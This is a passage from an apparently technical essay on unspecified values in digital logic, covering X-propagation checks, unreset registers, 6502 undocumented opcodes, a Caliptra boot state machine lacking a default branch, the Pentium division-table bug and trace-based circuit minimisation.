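A simulator that merges both branches still covers only the inputs in its tests, whereas a formal X-propagation tool considers every possible sequence of inputs. The tool generates a list of assertions from the code, each stating that no X can reach a particular clock, reset, output port, or "if" or "case" condition. For each assertion, it may find a proof, a counterexample showing how an X gets there, or a bounded proof, which rules out a violation only within a certain number of clock cycles.

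Zhao and colleagues ran such a tool on the module that contained the state machine. Many assertions failed, and the counterexamples led back to the out-of-range index. They admit that they picked this module with hindsight and would probably have started with the whole audio block if they hadn't known about the fault. When they tried that with the same two-hour limit, the tool found no violations. It returned a bounded proof for every assertion, which was little help because the engineers knew the fault was there.

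A less demanding check, which tests only whether an index can ever go outside its array, did find the fault in the whole block. The tool generates this check from the code for each array and searches for a sequence of inputs that sends the index out of range. It needed almost no preparation and quickly found many failures, each with an example. The search is presumably easier because it can stop at the index, while the X-propagation tool has to follow the consequences through the rest of the design. For the same reason, the check cannot show whether an out-of-range index does any harm.

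The engineers concluded that a team should look for the sources of Xs first. Designers can run the index check as soon as their code compiles, before there is a test bench. Zhao and colleagues would then apply the X-propagation tool to the smallest module that both produces and uses the X, and use a merging simulator for whatever the tool fails to prove.

### A power controller with an unreset register

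The paper's other case is a controller that puts the four cores of an application processor to sleep and wakes them. Its engineers had run extensive random and directed simulations. They had also run a lint tool, which scans code for suspicious patterns, and the designer had waived its warnings.

The unspecified value in this case came from a register. When a chip powers up, each register settles at 0 or 1. A reset signal then sets registers to known values, but designers leave some without a reset to save area or wiring, or to meet a speed target. A simulator shows such a register as X until something writes to it.

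Broadcom used a formal tool to list the registers that were still X after the controller's reset. It found four, and each stayed X for only one clock cycle. One of them, strong_switch_timeout, looked suspicious because of the logic it fed. The X-propagation tool took a few minutes to set up and soon reported several violations, all caused by this register. In simulation, the register's X kept the controller in its power-on state during the first cycle. On a chip, the controller could have jumped straight to either of two other states, which the designer had not intended. Broadcom found the fault before tape-out.

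In the power controller, the designer omitted the reset, so the register's electrical behaviour, not the synthesis tool, would have set the unspecified bit at power-up. That bit could differ between two chips made from the same netlist, or between power-ups of the same chip. In the audio block, the designer's mistake produced the index of 17, but synthesis determined what the selection logic returned for it, and every chip made from that netlist contains the same logic. In both cases, the Verilog standard determined what the simulators did.

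A remedy for one kind of fault can therefore miss the other. ARM's practice of replacing don't-cares with fixed values before verification wouldn't expose an unreset register, because the code contains no X to replace. For such registers, Turpin suggests running the tests once with every register set to 1 just before the reset and once with every register set to 0, or starting from random values. Zhao and colleagues object that this can't cover every case, since even 32 unreset bits have about four billion possible starting values.

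They would rather reset every register, especially those that affect control signals, clocks and resets. Turpin allows an exception for large data registers, where resets need too much wiring. An engineer quoted by Narain complains that adding resets wherever Xprop reported a problem made a design too large and made it use too much power. Zhao and colleagues argue that the savings from omitting resets seldom justify the risk, and that designers misjudge which registers are safe. The starting value of a clock divider, which produces a slower clock from a faster one, matters if any circuit downstream responds to the slower clock's falling edge, yet many publications claim that the divider needs no reset because its output can start at either 0 or 1.

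### Few public failures

Zhao and colleagues mention many faulty chips but describe only Broadcom's. Public accounts of such failures are scarce, and none seems to name a chip that failed because of an X its designer wrote as a don't-care. Broadcom's audio block comes close, but an accidental index left its output unspecified, and the paper doesn't identify the chip.

The nearest match in mechanism is a consultant's story about a large custom chip, which Cummings (1999) repeats in *"full_case parallel_case", the Evil Twins of Verilog Synthesis*. To make the logic smaller and faster, somebody had added a comment with the same kind of promise as in ARM's bus-size logic. The RTL simulations worked but the netlist didn't, and simulating the netlist failed to reveal the problem. The company had to redesign the chip, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and delayed the product by months.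 Cummings doesn't name the company or explain which conditions overlapped, so nobody can check the story.

Showing that synthesis tools make such changes is easier than finding a chip that failed because of one. Cummings demonstrates another comment, which tells the synthesis tool to treat every case the designer hasn't listed as a don't-care. The example is a decoder that should switch on one of four outputs only while an enable input is 1. Its "case" statement lists the four patterns in which enable is 1, and an earlier line sets all outputs to 0 for the rest. With the comment added, the tool ignored that earlier line and removed the enable input from the logic, so the synthesized decoder could never be switched off.

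Wood shows that the newer keyword "unique" can have an equally drastic effect. Wood's example tests four conditions in order and outputs 0 for any of the first three and 1 for the last. Without the keyword, synthesis builds more than 80 gates. With it, the tool can assume that exactly one condition holds, so it needs to check only the last, and the whole block becomes a single wire. Unlike the comments that Cummings describes, the keyword also makes the simulator print a warning when two conditions hold at once. Wood advises engineers to turn these warnings into errors.

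The public record of design errors in spaceflight covers much more than don't-cares. *Logic Design Pathology and Space Flight Electronics*, by Katz, Barto and Erickson, examines logic errors that appeared in missions and in the last stages of ground testing. The NASA Office of Logic Design has guidance on lock-up states, which are unused states that a state machine cannot escape. The office warns that many engineers now design these machines in a hardware language and "never see the logic", which calls for extreme care in critical applications.

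Some engineers doubt that the problem deserves so much effort. Narain quotes one, unnamed, who spent weeks tracing Xs through netlist simulations, then gave up and sent the design for manufacture. The chip "worked fine". Narain, who founded Real Intent, uses the story to advertise a tool that removes false Xs. We cannot tell how common the faults are from this one chip or from the scarcity of reported failures, since companies have little reason to publish their mistakes and some may never identify the cause.

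## The undocumented instructions of the 6502 processor

Unspecified behaviour is easier to study in early home computers, because their owners could test what the processor did with inputs that the manual left out. MOS Technology introduced the 6502 in 1975. The Apple II used it, and the Atari 2600, the Commodore 64 and the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) used close variants. The first byte of each 6502 instruction selects the operation. MOS Technology defined instructions for 151 of the byte's 256 possible values, and hobbyists have since worked out what the other 105 do.

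### A decoder that ignores some bits

The processor carries out each instruction in steps, such as fetching an address or copying a value into a register. Its decoder has 130 lines. Each line compares the instruction's code and the current step with a fixed pattern, and turns on if they match. Further logic combines the active lines into control signals for the rest of the chip.

A pattern can require a bit to be 1 or 0, or ignore it. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6507 Decode ROM*, a transcription of the decoder in the Atari 2600's variant of the 6502, contains the pattern xxx011xx, where x marks an ignored bit. The line with this pattern fires for 32 codes. Most of these are for instructions that use data at a 16-bit address, so "load", "add" and "compare" can share the steps that fetch it. Ignoring bits simplifies the decoder in the same way as it simplifies the circuit for the digit 9,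 which tests two bits out of four.

No defined code ends in the bits 11, so the designers could simplify how the decoder handles the last two bits. The decoder's lines read these bits through three group signals. Group 1 is on if the last bit is 1, group 2 is on if the second-last bit is 1, and group 3 is on if both are 0. A code ending in 11 therefore turns on both groups 1 and 2. Turning group 1 off whenever the second-last bit is 1 would prevent this, but it would take extra logic and make no difference to any defined code.

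Programmers write the codes in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits and the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15. AF is therefore 1010 1111. Its three neighbours are defined, and load a value from memory into one of the registers Y, A and X:

| Code | Bits | "Load A" line: 101xxxxx and group 1 | "Load X" line: 101xxxxx and group 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10101100 | no | no | loads Y |
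| AD | 10101101 | fires | no | loads A |
| AE | 10101110 | no | fires | loads X |
| AF | 10101111 | fires | fires | loads A and X |

The chip fetches the address in the same way for all four codes, because the lines that control those steps ignore the last two bits. The value from memory then arrives on a shared set of wires inside the chip. One control signal copies it into register A and another copies it into register X, and opcode AF switches on both. Programmers call the resulting instruction LAX.

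### Useful, harmful and unstable codes

masswerk.at's *6502 "Illegal" Opcodes Demystified* catalogues all 105 undefined codes. Of these, 64 end in 11 and combine the two codes just before them, as AF does. Another 27 do nothing, often because they pair an operation with a place where it makes no sense. Code 80, for example, ought to store Y in the instruction's own operand. Twelve codes freeze the processor. The last two, 9C and 9E, store a register in memory unreliably.

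Two combined instructions sometimes interfere with each other instead of both taking effect. Code 8F combines "store A" with "store X", so both registers put their values on the same wires. A wire carries a 1 only if both registers have a 1 in that position, so the code stores A AND X in memory, which no defined instruction does.

The twelve freezing codes, including 02, all end in the hexadecimal digit 2. The processor tracks its current step with a single 1 that moves along a row of bits at each clock tick. Normally, a decoder line ends the instruction by sending the 1 back to the start. No line does so for these codes, so the 1 moves off the end of the row, after which no line can match. masswerk.at instead describes the processor as stuck in one early step. In both accounts, the instruction never finishes. The processor responds to interrupts only between instructions, so only a reset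 can restart it.

Code B2 is one of the twelve that freeze the processor. Its neighbour B1 is an ordinary "load A", and B3 activates the lines of both. B3 loads both A and X without freezing the processor, because the lines it shares with B1 end the instruction. In every code ending in binary 11, if one half would freeze the processor on its own, the other half still ends the instruction.

The unstable codes are harder to explain from the decoder alone. Code 8B puts A, X and the operand on the internal wires at once and stores the result in A. masswerk.at gives the result as (A OR c) AND X AND operand, where c is typically 00, EE or FF, depending on the production series, the temperature and perhaps other factors. If A is 00, X is FF and the operand is 5A, the result is 00, 4A or 5A, depending on c. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6502 Unsupported Opcodes*, such results can arise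 when two parts of the circuit drive a wire to opposite values, or when the chip reads a wire that nothing is driving. These codes therefore have no single behavior that a simulator with fixed outputs could reproduce for every chip.

Most of the undefined codes, though, behave in ways that follow from the decoder's patterns. MOS Technology chose which lines each of the 151 defined codes would activate, and the undefined codes activate those same lines in combinations that nobody planned. An engineer who knew the patterns could have predicted what AF would do without running it, but could not have assumed that a code would work because its neighbours did. B2, which locks up the processor, differs from the ordinary B1 by only two bits.

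### Programs that relied on undefined codes

Programmers could rely on most of these codes because they behaved the same way on chip after chip. One contributor to the newsgroup discussion *6502 illegal opcodes questions* (Ticmanis, 2006) had tested a Rockwell 6502 in 1995 and found almost the same results as a 1981 article had reported for a Synertek 6502. Both manufacturers probably used MOS Technology's original chip layout. Another contributor claims that very few of the codes worked on more than one version of the chip, but this recollection is weaker evidence than the test.

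Undefined instructions were attractive partly because they could save time. LAX takes four clock cycles to load A and X from a 16-bit address, while loading A and then copying it to X takes six. A contributor to the same discussion cites *Darwin 80%*, a graphics demonstration for the Commodore 64, as impossible without undefined codes. Its display routine has to change the graphics chip's settings at exact moments, and several of the instructions that do so are undefined.

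Other programmers wanted to make their code hard to read. The software preservationist 4am gives an example that begins with code 74, a two-byte instruction that does nothing. A disassembler, the tool that turns codes back into readable instructions, doesn't recognise 74 and starts again at the next byte. It then displays a jump that the processor never executes, because the processor skips that byte as part of the 74 instruction.

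Some programs used the codes by accident. NESdev Wiki's *CPU unofficial opcodes* lists a few NES games that contain them, including *Super Cars* (1991), which uses B3. In *Ninja Jajamaru-kun*, a collision with an enemy sends the processor into the middle of an instruction, where it reads the do-nothing code 04. When the player picks one of the games on a two-in-one cartridge, a faulty memory switch sends the processor into data that was never meant as code. It executes the bytes there, including the unstable 8B, until it happens to reach one that starts the game. A tester would have seen nothing wrong, because the fault shows up only on emulators (programs that imitate the console) that handle undefined codes differently.

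Michael Mahon, another contributor to the 2006 discussion, objects that when enough programs depend on undocumented behaviour, later versions of the chip have to preserve it. Mahon thinks this usually prevents useful improvements. Others reply that it hardly mattered on machines such as the Commodore 64, which, unlike the Apple II, never moved to a new processor.

### What the 65C02 does with the same codes

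The 65C02, a later version by Western Design Center, assigns new instructions to some of the codes the 6502 left undefined and makes the rest do nothing. The company's *W65C02S Data Sheet*, for the current version, lists 212 defined codes, 61 more than the 6502 had. It also specifies the length and timing of the other 44, which are no-ops reserved for future use. Most take one byte and one clock cycle, but 5C takes three bytes and eight cycles.

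The chip that Apple used had fewer new instructions. David Empson explains in the 2006 discussion that all 64 codes ending in 11 were no-ops on it. Western Design Center later assigned about half of them to instructions that the manufacturer Rockwell had introduced, so some codes have had three meanings:

| Code | 6502 | Apple's 65C02 | Current W65C02S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | freezes | does nothing | does nothing |
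| 74 | does nothing | stores 0 in memory | stores 0 in memory |
| B2 | freezes | loads A | loads A |
| AF | loads A and X | does nothing | branches if bit 2 of a byte in memory is 1 |
| FF | adds 1 to a byte in memory and subtracts the result from A | does nothing | branches if bit 7 of a byte in memory is 1 |

Peter Ferrie, who drew on 4am's research for a survey of Apple II copy protection, describes two games that had different results on the new chip. Datasoft's *Dig Dug* begins with code 74. On the 65C02, this writes a 0 to a part of memory the game isn't using yet. The new instruction is two bytes long, like the old one, so the processor continues from the right place and the game still runs.

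Ferrie reports that *Beer Run*, by contrast, doesn't work on the 65C02. The game uses the instruction FF to compute a key that it later needs to decipher some values. With A and the byte in memory both at 0, the 6502 raises the byte to 1 and subtracts it from A, which gives −1, or FF in a single byte. Ferrie attributes the failure on the 65C02 to the chip hanging on undefined codes that received no new meaning. The data sheet contradicts this explanation, but a no-op would break the game too. A would stay at 0, and since the no-op takes only one byte, the processor would read the next byte, 00, as an instruction. That instruction is a software interrupt on this family of processors, so the program would immediately leave its intended path.

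The calculation also depends on the carry flag, a bit used in subtraction, but *Beer Run* never sets it. A routine in the Apple's built-in software happens to leave the flag at 1, and Ferrie suspects that the game's programmers may not have known.

Commodore owners ran into the same problem when they added a SuperCPU, an accelerator built around the 65816, a 16-bit successor to the 65C02. Kaiser, writing on a mailing list about old computers, reports that commercial titles with undefined codes in their copy-protected loaders inevitably crash on the SuperCPU. The demo *Oneder* avoids this by checking which processor it is running on and, if it finds a 65816, switching to slower code that uses only defined instructions.

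The specified no-ops made such checks easier. Empson describes a routine that first performs a decimal addition, because the 6502 sets one flag incorrectly there and later chips don't. If the result rules out a 6502, the routine can safely try an instruction that exists only on the 65816, since a 65C02 will do nothing. On a 6502, the same opcode might overwrite a register or freeze the machine. Even so, a program that treats FF as a permanent no-op would go wrong on the current W65C02S, because an opcode "reserved for future use" may behave differently on later chips.

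### The boot state machine in Caliptra

State machines in current chips can have the same kind of gap. Caliptra, an open-source hardware block to which Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA contributed, checks a data-centre chip's code and configuration as the chip starts up. The CHIPS Alliance, which publishes the specification, intends chip makers to adopt the reference code unchanged, so one mistake in that code could end up in many products.

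Cerrutti (2026), in *Verifying a Caliptra Boot-FSM Bug with mununu*, examines the state machine that takes the block from reset to normal operation. Three bits hold the machine's state, and five of their eight possible values have names: idle (000), fuse (001), firmware reset (010), wait (011) and done (100). The faulty version has a "case" statement with a branch for each named state but no default for the other three values, 101, 110 and 111.

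These values shouldn't occur in normal operation, but Cerrutti lists several ways they could, including a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and an unstable signal just as the reset ends. In the done state, flipping either of the last two bits produces an unnamed value. The next state then depends on how the design tools handled the missing branches. The machine might keep its old state or jump to an arbitrary one. Done is the only named state whose first bit is 1, so the smallest logic could recognise it by that bit alone and treat all three unnamed values as done. If the first bit flipped during the fuse state, changing 001 to 101, the block could then behave as if it had finished booting.

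MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public list of common hardware and software weaknesses, gives a similar "case" statement as an example of a faulty state machine. According to the entry, which GCVE reproduces as *CWE 1245*, an attacker might gain extra privileges or push the machine into a state that only a reset can clear, much as a freezing code does to the 6502. MITRE recommends handling every unused state with a default statement.

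The fix for Caliptra is one line, a default branch that gives all three unnamed values the same next state. If that state is idle, a machine that lands on 101 returns to the start of the boot sequence. No normal sequence of inputs leads to the unnamed values, so a synthesis tool may remove the logic for the new branch as unreachable. Engineers therefore still need to check the netlist.

Cerrutti calls the faulty code a "_pre_fix variant" and uses it to demonstrate mununu, an open-source verification tool. It is unclear whether any released version of Caliptra contained this code, so the example shows how such a fault works but is not evidence that a product had one. A lint tool would easily flag the missing default but could not determine whether the machine can ever reach the unnamed values. Cerrutti observes that teams with thousands of such warnings tend to postpone those that look harmless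 because a reset always leads to idle.

A default branch also does not handle a bit flip from one named state to another, such as from wait (011) to firmware reset (010). Texas Instruments describes a state machine whose codes differ from each other in at least two bits, so any single flip produces an invalid code and the machine returns to idle. Three bits provide only four such codes, so Caliptra's five states would need a fourth bit.

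## The Pentium's division table and its unused entries

Unlike Caliptra's faulty state machine, which had no rule for its unused values, Intel's 1993 Pentium processor set every unused entry in its division table to 0. Five of those entries turned out to be reachable, and the 0s in them gave wrong answers.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, discovered the problem in 1994. The reciprocal of 824,633,702,441 came out wrong on three Pentium computers but right on older machines. Intel had already found the fault in its own tests and considered it trivial. It first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. That December, after weeks of bad publicity and IBM's decision to stop shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

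Engineers and mathematicians soon worked out most of the table from the chip's wrong answers. Decades later, Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table directly from a faulty and a repaired Pentium by tracing their transistors under a microscope. The repaired table needed less logic than the faulty one.

### Looking up one digit at a time

Intel's previous processor, the 486, produced one bit of a quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium produces two, using a method called SRT after its inventors, Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. As in long division, the chip chooses a digit at each step, subtracts that multiple of the divisor and shifts the remainder. In SRT, though, digits can be negative. To divide 87 by 3, one could choose 3 as the first digit, which leaves 87 − 90 = −3, and then −1 as the second. The answer is 30 − 1 = 29. Because a later digit can make up for one that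 was slightly too large, the chip can choose each digit from a table, using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor.

The Pentium works in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, gives the rule for each step:

new remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The remainder must stay between −8/3 and 8/3 of the divisor. At the upper limit, the digit 2 gives 4 × (8/3 − 2) = 8/3, so the remainder stays there. Some remainders allow more than one digit. For example, both 1 and 2 work when the remainder is between 4/3 and 5/3 of the divisor. But if the table supplies an invalid digit, the remainder leaves the permitted range and no later digit can correct the answer. Edelman calls the belief that later digits can correct it "a popular misconception".

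The table has 2,048 entries, with 16 columns for the divisor, which the chip scales to lie between 1 and 2, and 128 rows for remainders from −8 to 8 in steps of 1/8. Large areas at the top and bottom are for remainders beyond the limit, so a correct division never uses them. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, notes that designers can fill such entries with whatever value uses the least power, which was apparently 0.

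### An edge one row too low

The entries for the digit 2 should extend up to the line where the remainder is 8/3 of the divisor. Shirriff found that Intel's entries instead stop at a parallel line 1/8 lower. As a result, in each of the 16 columns, the highest entry that should hold 2 holds 0.

The difference of 1/8 comes from a shortcut in the chip's addition. Carrying digits across a long number takes time, so the chip stores the remainder as two numbers without fully adding them at each step. For the table lookup, it adds only their leading bits. Ignoring the other bits can make the result one row too low, so each entry must hold a digit that also works for remainders in the row above.

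This makes the rule for the digit 1 stricter, because a remainder in the row above may be too large for a 1. The highest row that can hold a 1 moves down by one. The top edge of the 2s should stay where it is, since the chip still looks up some of the largest remainders in their own row. Shirriff concludes that Intel mistakenly lowered this edge too, as Pratt had suspected in 1995.

Pratt also worked out what happens when a division reaches a bad entry. Suppose the divisor is just under 1.125 and the remainder just under 3. The right digit is 2, which gives a new remainder of about 4 × (3 − 2.25) = 3. The faulty table gives 0, so the chip subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4 to get 12. Its number format covers only −8 to 8, so it reads 12 as −4. That is below this divisor's lower limit of −3, so it falls in the unused area at the bottom of the table. The chip looks up another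 0 there and multiplies by 4 again to get −16, which it reads as 0. The division has lost the whole remainder of 3 after taking two digits in a row from entries Intel had not expected it to use.

Tim Coe, a chip designer at Vitesse Semiconductor, discovered the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.33382 to six figures, but the Pentium gives 1.33374 (Janeba, 1995, *The Pentium Problem*).

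### Why only five of the sixteen mattered

Shirriff simulated the division method, choosing at random wherever two digits were valid. The simulation used all 16 missing entries, often enough that perhaps one division in a thousand would have gone wrong.

Where the mathematics allows either of two digits, the real table tends to hold the larger one. This subtracts more from the remainder and keeps it away from the top edge. With exact addition, that would have put all 16 missing entries out of reach, but the addition shortcut leaves a rare path to five of them. Whether a missing entry was reachable therefore depended on Intel's choices in other entries, and replacing one valid digit with another could have made an unreachable entry reachable.

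Edelman proves that a division can reach one of the five bad entries only from the entry directly below it, and only at the ninth step or later. The first eight digits are therefore always correct, and when both numbers lie between 1 and 2, the answer is off by at most about 0.00005. Coe and Tang (1995), in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, showed that bits 5 to 10 of the divisor must all be 1 for a division to reach a bad entry. The divisor in Coe's example, 3,145,727, meets this condition because it is one less than 3 × 2²⁰, so its binary form contains a long run of ones.

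About one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers goes wrong. Sharangpani and Barton estimated in their 1994 white paper for Intel, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, that an average user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM estimated that errors could occur as often as once every 24 days. Gwennap objected in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that IBM's figure assumed one spreadsheet user would do 4.2 million divisions a day, and ignored that most of them would repeat earlier ones. Shirriff largely agrees with Intel, and found no convincing case of anyone but Nicely noticing the fault in actual use.

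But ordinary data are not random, and the average over random inputs did not show that errors were fairly common in one small region. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another. One in 400 of these divisions had a relative error of at least one in a million. Shirriff considers such numbers contrived, though rounding can produce values just below a whole number. Gwennap reports IBM's example of 4.1 − 1.1, whose result a computer may store as slightly less than 3.

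### Tests that relied on the same belief

The Pentium had a self-test circuit that stepped through the table's entries in a scrambled order and combined the outputs into a checksum. The checksum would reveal almost any manufacturing defect, but not this fault, because the table held exactly the values Intel intended.

Pratt draws the more general lesson that engineers don't try to write tests for table entries they believe no input can reach, so if they are wrong about an entry, it goes untested. Random tests don't depend on that belief, but they trigger the fault only once in 9 billion divisions on average. Edelman recommends a test program by William Kahan that concentrates on numbers near the boundaries between digits, where mistakes are more likely.

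Another approach is to check the table itself. Edelman describes Randal Bryant's method for verifying that the remainder stays within its limits after each step. Such a checker also needs correct information about which entries a division can reach. Five entries near the bottom of the Pentium's table hold a digit, but no division can reach them. A checker that treats these entries as reachable could reject a valid table, much as ARM's strict equivalence check reports harmless don't-cares.

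Pratt thought that checking a proof by hand was worse than useless, because it gives engineers a reason to skip a computer-checked proof. Intel later employed people to write computer-checked proofs. *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT Quotient and Square Root Digit Selection Tables* (Russinoff, 2013) gives one for a related division design and a verified procedure for testing whether a proposed table is acceptable.

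### A script error or a mathematical one

According to Intel's white paper by Sharangpani and Barton, engineers generated the table correctly, but an error in the script they wrote to transfer it to the hardware left out a few entries.

Shirriff doubts Intel's explanation because the missing entries follow the wrong line in every column, which is the pattern a mistake in a formula would produce. The white paper also mentions only a few missing entries, but the chip has 16. Shirriff suspects that the "script" was the program that calculated the table, which would make Intel's statement technically true but misleading.

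Others blame a faulty proof. Janeba mentions claims that somebody had wrongly proved the entries would never be used. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, wrote that managers had pressed the engineers to shrink the table and that the proof behind the change was wrong. He also wrote that the Pentium had originally used the 486's table, but Shirriff points out that the 486 had no such table. Shirriff adds that the Pentium's designers left eight rows of the circuit empty, which they could have removed if they had needed the space.

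In a comment on Shirriff's article, a reader signing as Terje, who claims to have co-written an early paper on the fault, offers another explanation, that Intel had proved the bottom half of the table correct and assumed the top half was its mirror image. Edelman had also speculated that a false assumption of symmetry contributed to the error. An exact mirror image would have put the top edge too high rather than too low. But the bottom edge does need to move down by 1/8, and moving the top edge down by the same amount would remove exactly the 16 entries that Shirriff found missing.

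If Intel's account is right, a clerical error left the five entries at the default value, and nobody need have believed that they were unreachable. Shirriff's evidence from the chip makes it more likely that the designers did hold this false belief. The edge of the table's region of 2s marks the largest remainder they thought could occur, and they drew it in the wrong place.

### The repair removed a third of the logic

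Shirriff found that Intel repaired the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry as well as the five bad ones, and that the logic shrank from 112 terms to 74. Gwennap had reported in 1994 that Intel made the more obvious repair, adding a few terms to the logic to put a 2 in just the five bad entries.

The Pentium encodes the table's 2,048 entries in a programmable logic array instead of storing them one by one. The array is a grid of transistors in which each row, or term, matches one pattern of input bits, like a line in the 6502's decoder. One term ignores six bits and so covers 64 entries. A term's entries have to line up with the binary addresses, so it can cover a large rectangular block but not an area with a sloping edge.

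In the faulty table, the area of 2s had a sloping edge on each side. The inner edge, where the 2s meet the 1s, is necessary because it determines which digit the chip uses. The outer edge, where the 2s met the unused zeros, needed extra terms for each step along it. Intel's repair put a 2 in every unused entry, which removed the outer edge and its extra terms. The array stayed the same size on the chip, with 46 of its 120 rows now empty. The repair also meant that nobody had to calculate the position of the outer edge correctly.

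The table stores only the size of each digit and takes the sign from the remainder, so the new entries mean 2 at the top and −2 at the bottom. These values suit a misplaced edge, because larger remainders need larger digits. The repair works because the five entries were within the limit, which is 8/3 of the divisor. It would not correct a remainder that had exceeded the limit, because subtracting twice the divisor and multiplying by 4 would make the excess four times as large.

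Owners of faulty chips could also avoid the problem in software. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a method that checks each divisor and, if it could trigger the error, multiplies the dividend and divisor by the same constant before dividing. The quotient stays the same, but the division no longer reaches a bad entry. The method leaves the hardware fault in place and keeps inputs away from it, as Broadcom did by disabling channel 16.

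### What a minimiser would probably have done

The five zeros were set before logic minimisation, in a table that fixed the unused entries at 0. Intel probably used a program called Espresso to reduce the table to a small set of terms, although Shirriff could confirm this only for an earlier processor. Whichever program it was, it preserved the zeros. The fault came from a false belief that certain remainders could not occur, and from a default value that was wrong if they did.

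The Pentium case is therefore evidence against a general rule that simple completions are unsafe. The smallest completion of ARM's two-input circuit left an output stuck at 0, but in the Pentium, the 74-term table divided correctly and the 112-term table did not. The Pentium also shows a limit to ARM's advice to replace don't-cares with fixed values. Intel fixed its zeros before anyone tested the chip, but the tests almost never reached the five that caused errors.

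Intel could have declared the unused entries don't-cares instead, leaving the logic minimiser free to choose their values. It never built that version, so the result has to be inferred, but the table's structure gives a good indication. A perfect minimiser would have needed at most 74 terms, because it could have put a 2 in every unused entry, which takes 74.

A logic minimiser such as Espresso would probably have put a 2 in each of the five bad entries. Counting the rows upwards from a remainder of 0, these entries are in rows 23, 27, 31, 35 and 39 of their columns. The entry directly below each one must hold a 2. In binary, the row numbers in each pair differ only in the last bit. For example, 22 is 10110 and 23 is 10111. A term that covers the lower entry can therefore ignore the last bit and also cover the bad entry, without any extra logic. Minimisers are designed to make each term ignore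 as many bits as possible, so the Pentium would probably have divided correctly even though its designers had drawn the edge in the wrong place.

This isn't certain, because terms for the digit 1 could also have spread into the unused area. In the column where row 23 is bad, row 7 must hold a 1. In binary, row 7 is 00111 and row 23 is 10111, so they differ only in the first bit. A term for row 7 that ignored this bit would also switch on the output for 1 in row 23. The table would then output both 1 and 2, and the result would depend on how the rest of the divider handled that combination.

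Even a favourable result would have been luck, because the designers would still have believed no division could reach the five entries and would have had no reason to check what a later run of the minimiser put there.

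## Circuits minimised from examples or test traces

A minimiser would probably have filled the Pentium's five bad entries correctly, but only by luck. To measure how often a minimiser fills unspecified entries correctly, researchers can take a known function, hide most of its truth table and let a tool treat the hidden rows as don't-cares. They can then compare the circuit's outputs on those rows with the correct values. Chip designers have used the same procedure to save gates, and machine-learning researchers to make predictions.

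### Shrinking a chip to fit its workload

Companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks that do more than their product needs. *Logic Synthesis and Circuit Customization Using Extensive External Don't-Cares* (Chang, Bertacco and colleagues, 2010) describes SWEDE, a tool that removes the surplus logic automatically. Engineers run the application, or the block's existing tests, and record every input pattern that reaches the block. SWEDE treats all other patterns as don't-cares.

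The tool simulates the recorded patterns and lists the values each wire takes. If two wires have identical lists, it keeps one and removes the gates that only the other needed. It then looks for wires whose values vary little, cuts out the gates that drive each one, and uses a minimiser to rebuild them for the recorded patterns only.

Chang and colleagues demonstrate this on a circuit that adds two three-bit numbers, A and B. If A is always 3, 4 or 5 and B is always 1 or 7, only six of the 64 input patterns occur. Merging identical wires leaves 8 of the 15 gates. The rebuilding step then replaces three of these with two, and replaces a fourth, presumably the gate for the last bit of the sum, with an inverter. Because both values of B are odd, this bit is always the opposite of A's last bit, so the circuit can ignore B there. Any even B would then give a wrong sum. The circuit still adds correctly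 for 15 of the 58 patterns that never occurred.

The savings depend on how varied the workload is. On an Alpha processor with about 30,500 cells, SWEDE removed between 30% and 90% of the gates for five standard programs, using traces of up to half a million instructions. It removed far more gates for the compression program bzip2, which repeats a few operations, than for the compiler gcc. With random instructions, it could remove only 10%, even with a trace of just 6,400 instructions. A 16-bit multiplier that only had to convert between units of length, using six constants, shrank from 1,938 gates to 981. Chang and colleagues expect smaller circuits to use less power, but they measured only gate counts.

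### Inputs that the trace missed

Chang and colleagues tested the shrunken multiplier on other constants by using it to multiply every 16-bit number by each number from 100 to 199. The circuit got 29% of the products exactly right, and the average error was under 10%. The worst product, 56,685 × 188, was off by almost 99%.

ARM kept a don't-care only after proving that no input could reach it. A pattern's absence from a trace is much weaker evidence that the pattern can't occur. A processor receives data as well as instructions, so running the same program on a different file produces patterns that the trace lacks. Chang and colleagues don't report how the shrunken Alpha processor handles such a run.

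SWEDE can also check blocks whose test bench generates random inputs within stated constraints. It replaces each random value with a symbol that stands for every value the test bench could have chosen. It then simulates the original and the shrunken circuit for a number of clock cycles and undoes any change that makes their results differ. The shrunken circuit is therefore correct for every input the test bench could generate, including those it never did.

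Chang and colleagues tried this on DLX, a simple processor. When programs could use only addition and a do-nothing instruction, 34% of the registers never changed and SWEDE could remove them. With eight kinds of instruction, the figure fell to 10%. The proof covered ten clock cycles at a time, so it holds only if the processor's control registers return to their starting values every ten cycles. Programmers can ensure this by inserting do-nothing instructions. As with Broadcom's disabled channel, the hardware is safe only if the software keeps to the assumed restrictions.

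For inputs outside the test bench, Chang and colleagues suggest adding a circuit that either recognises valid inputs or checks results, and passing failures to a full-sized backup unit, which several shrunken units could share. They had not built the detector, and without one the shrunken circuit returns a wrong answer with no warning. They consider such errors acceptable for uses that can tolerate some, such as multimedia.

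### Ignoring a variable doubles the rows covered

*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* aims to get the missing rows right. It starts from a circuit with one AND gate for each known row whose output is 1. This circuit has memorised the table, because it outputs 0 for every missing row. Letting a gate ignore bits, as the minimiser did for the digit 9, makes it output 1 for missing rows too. Each ignored bit doubles the number of rows the gate matches, which gives the 2ⁿ rule. The added rows resemble the gate's original row because they agree with it on all the remaining bits.

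Decision trees ignore bits in the same way. A tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches an answer, so each path is an AND of the bits it tests. A random forest combines the votes of several trees.

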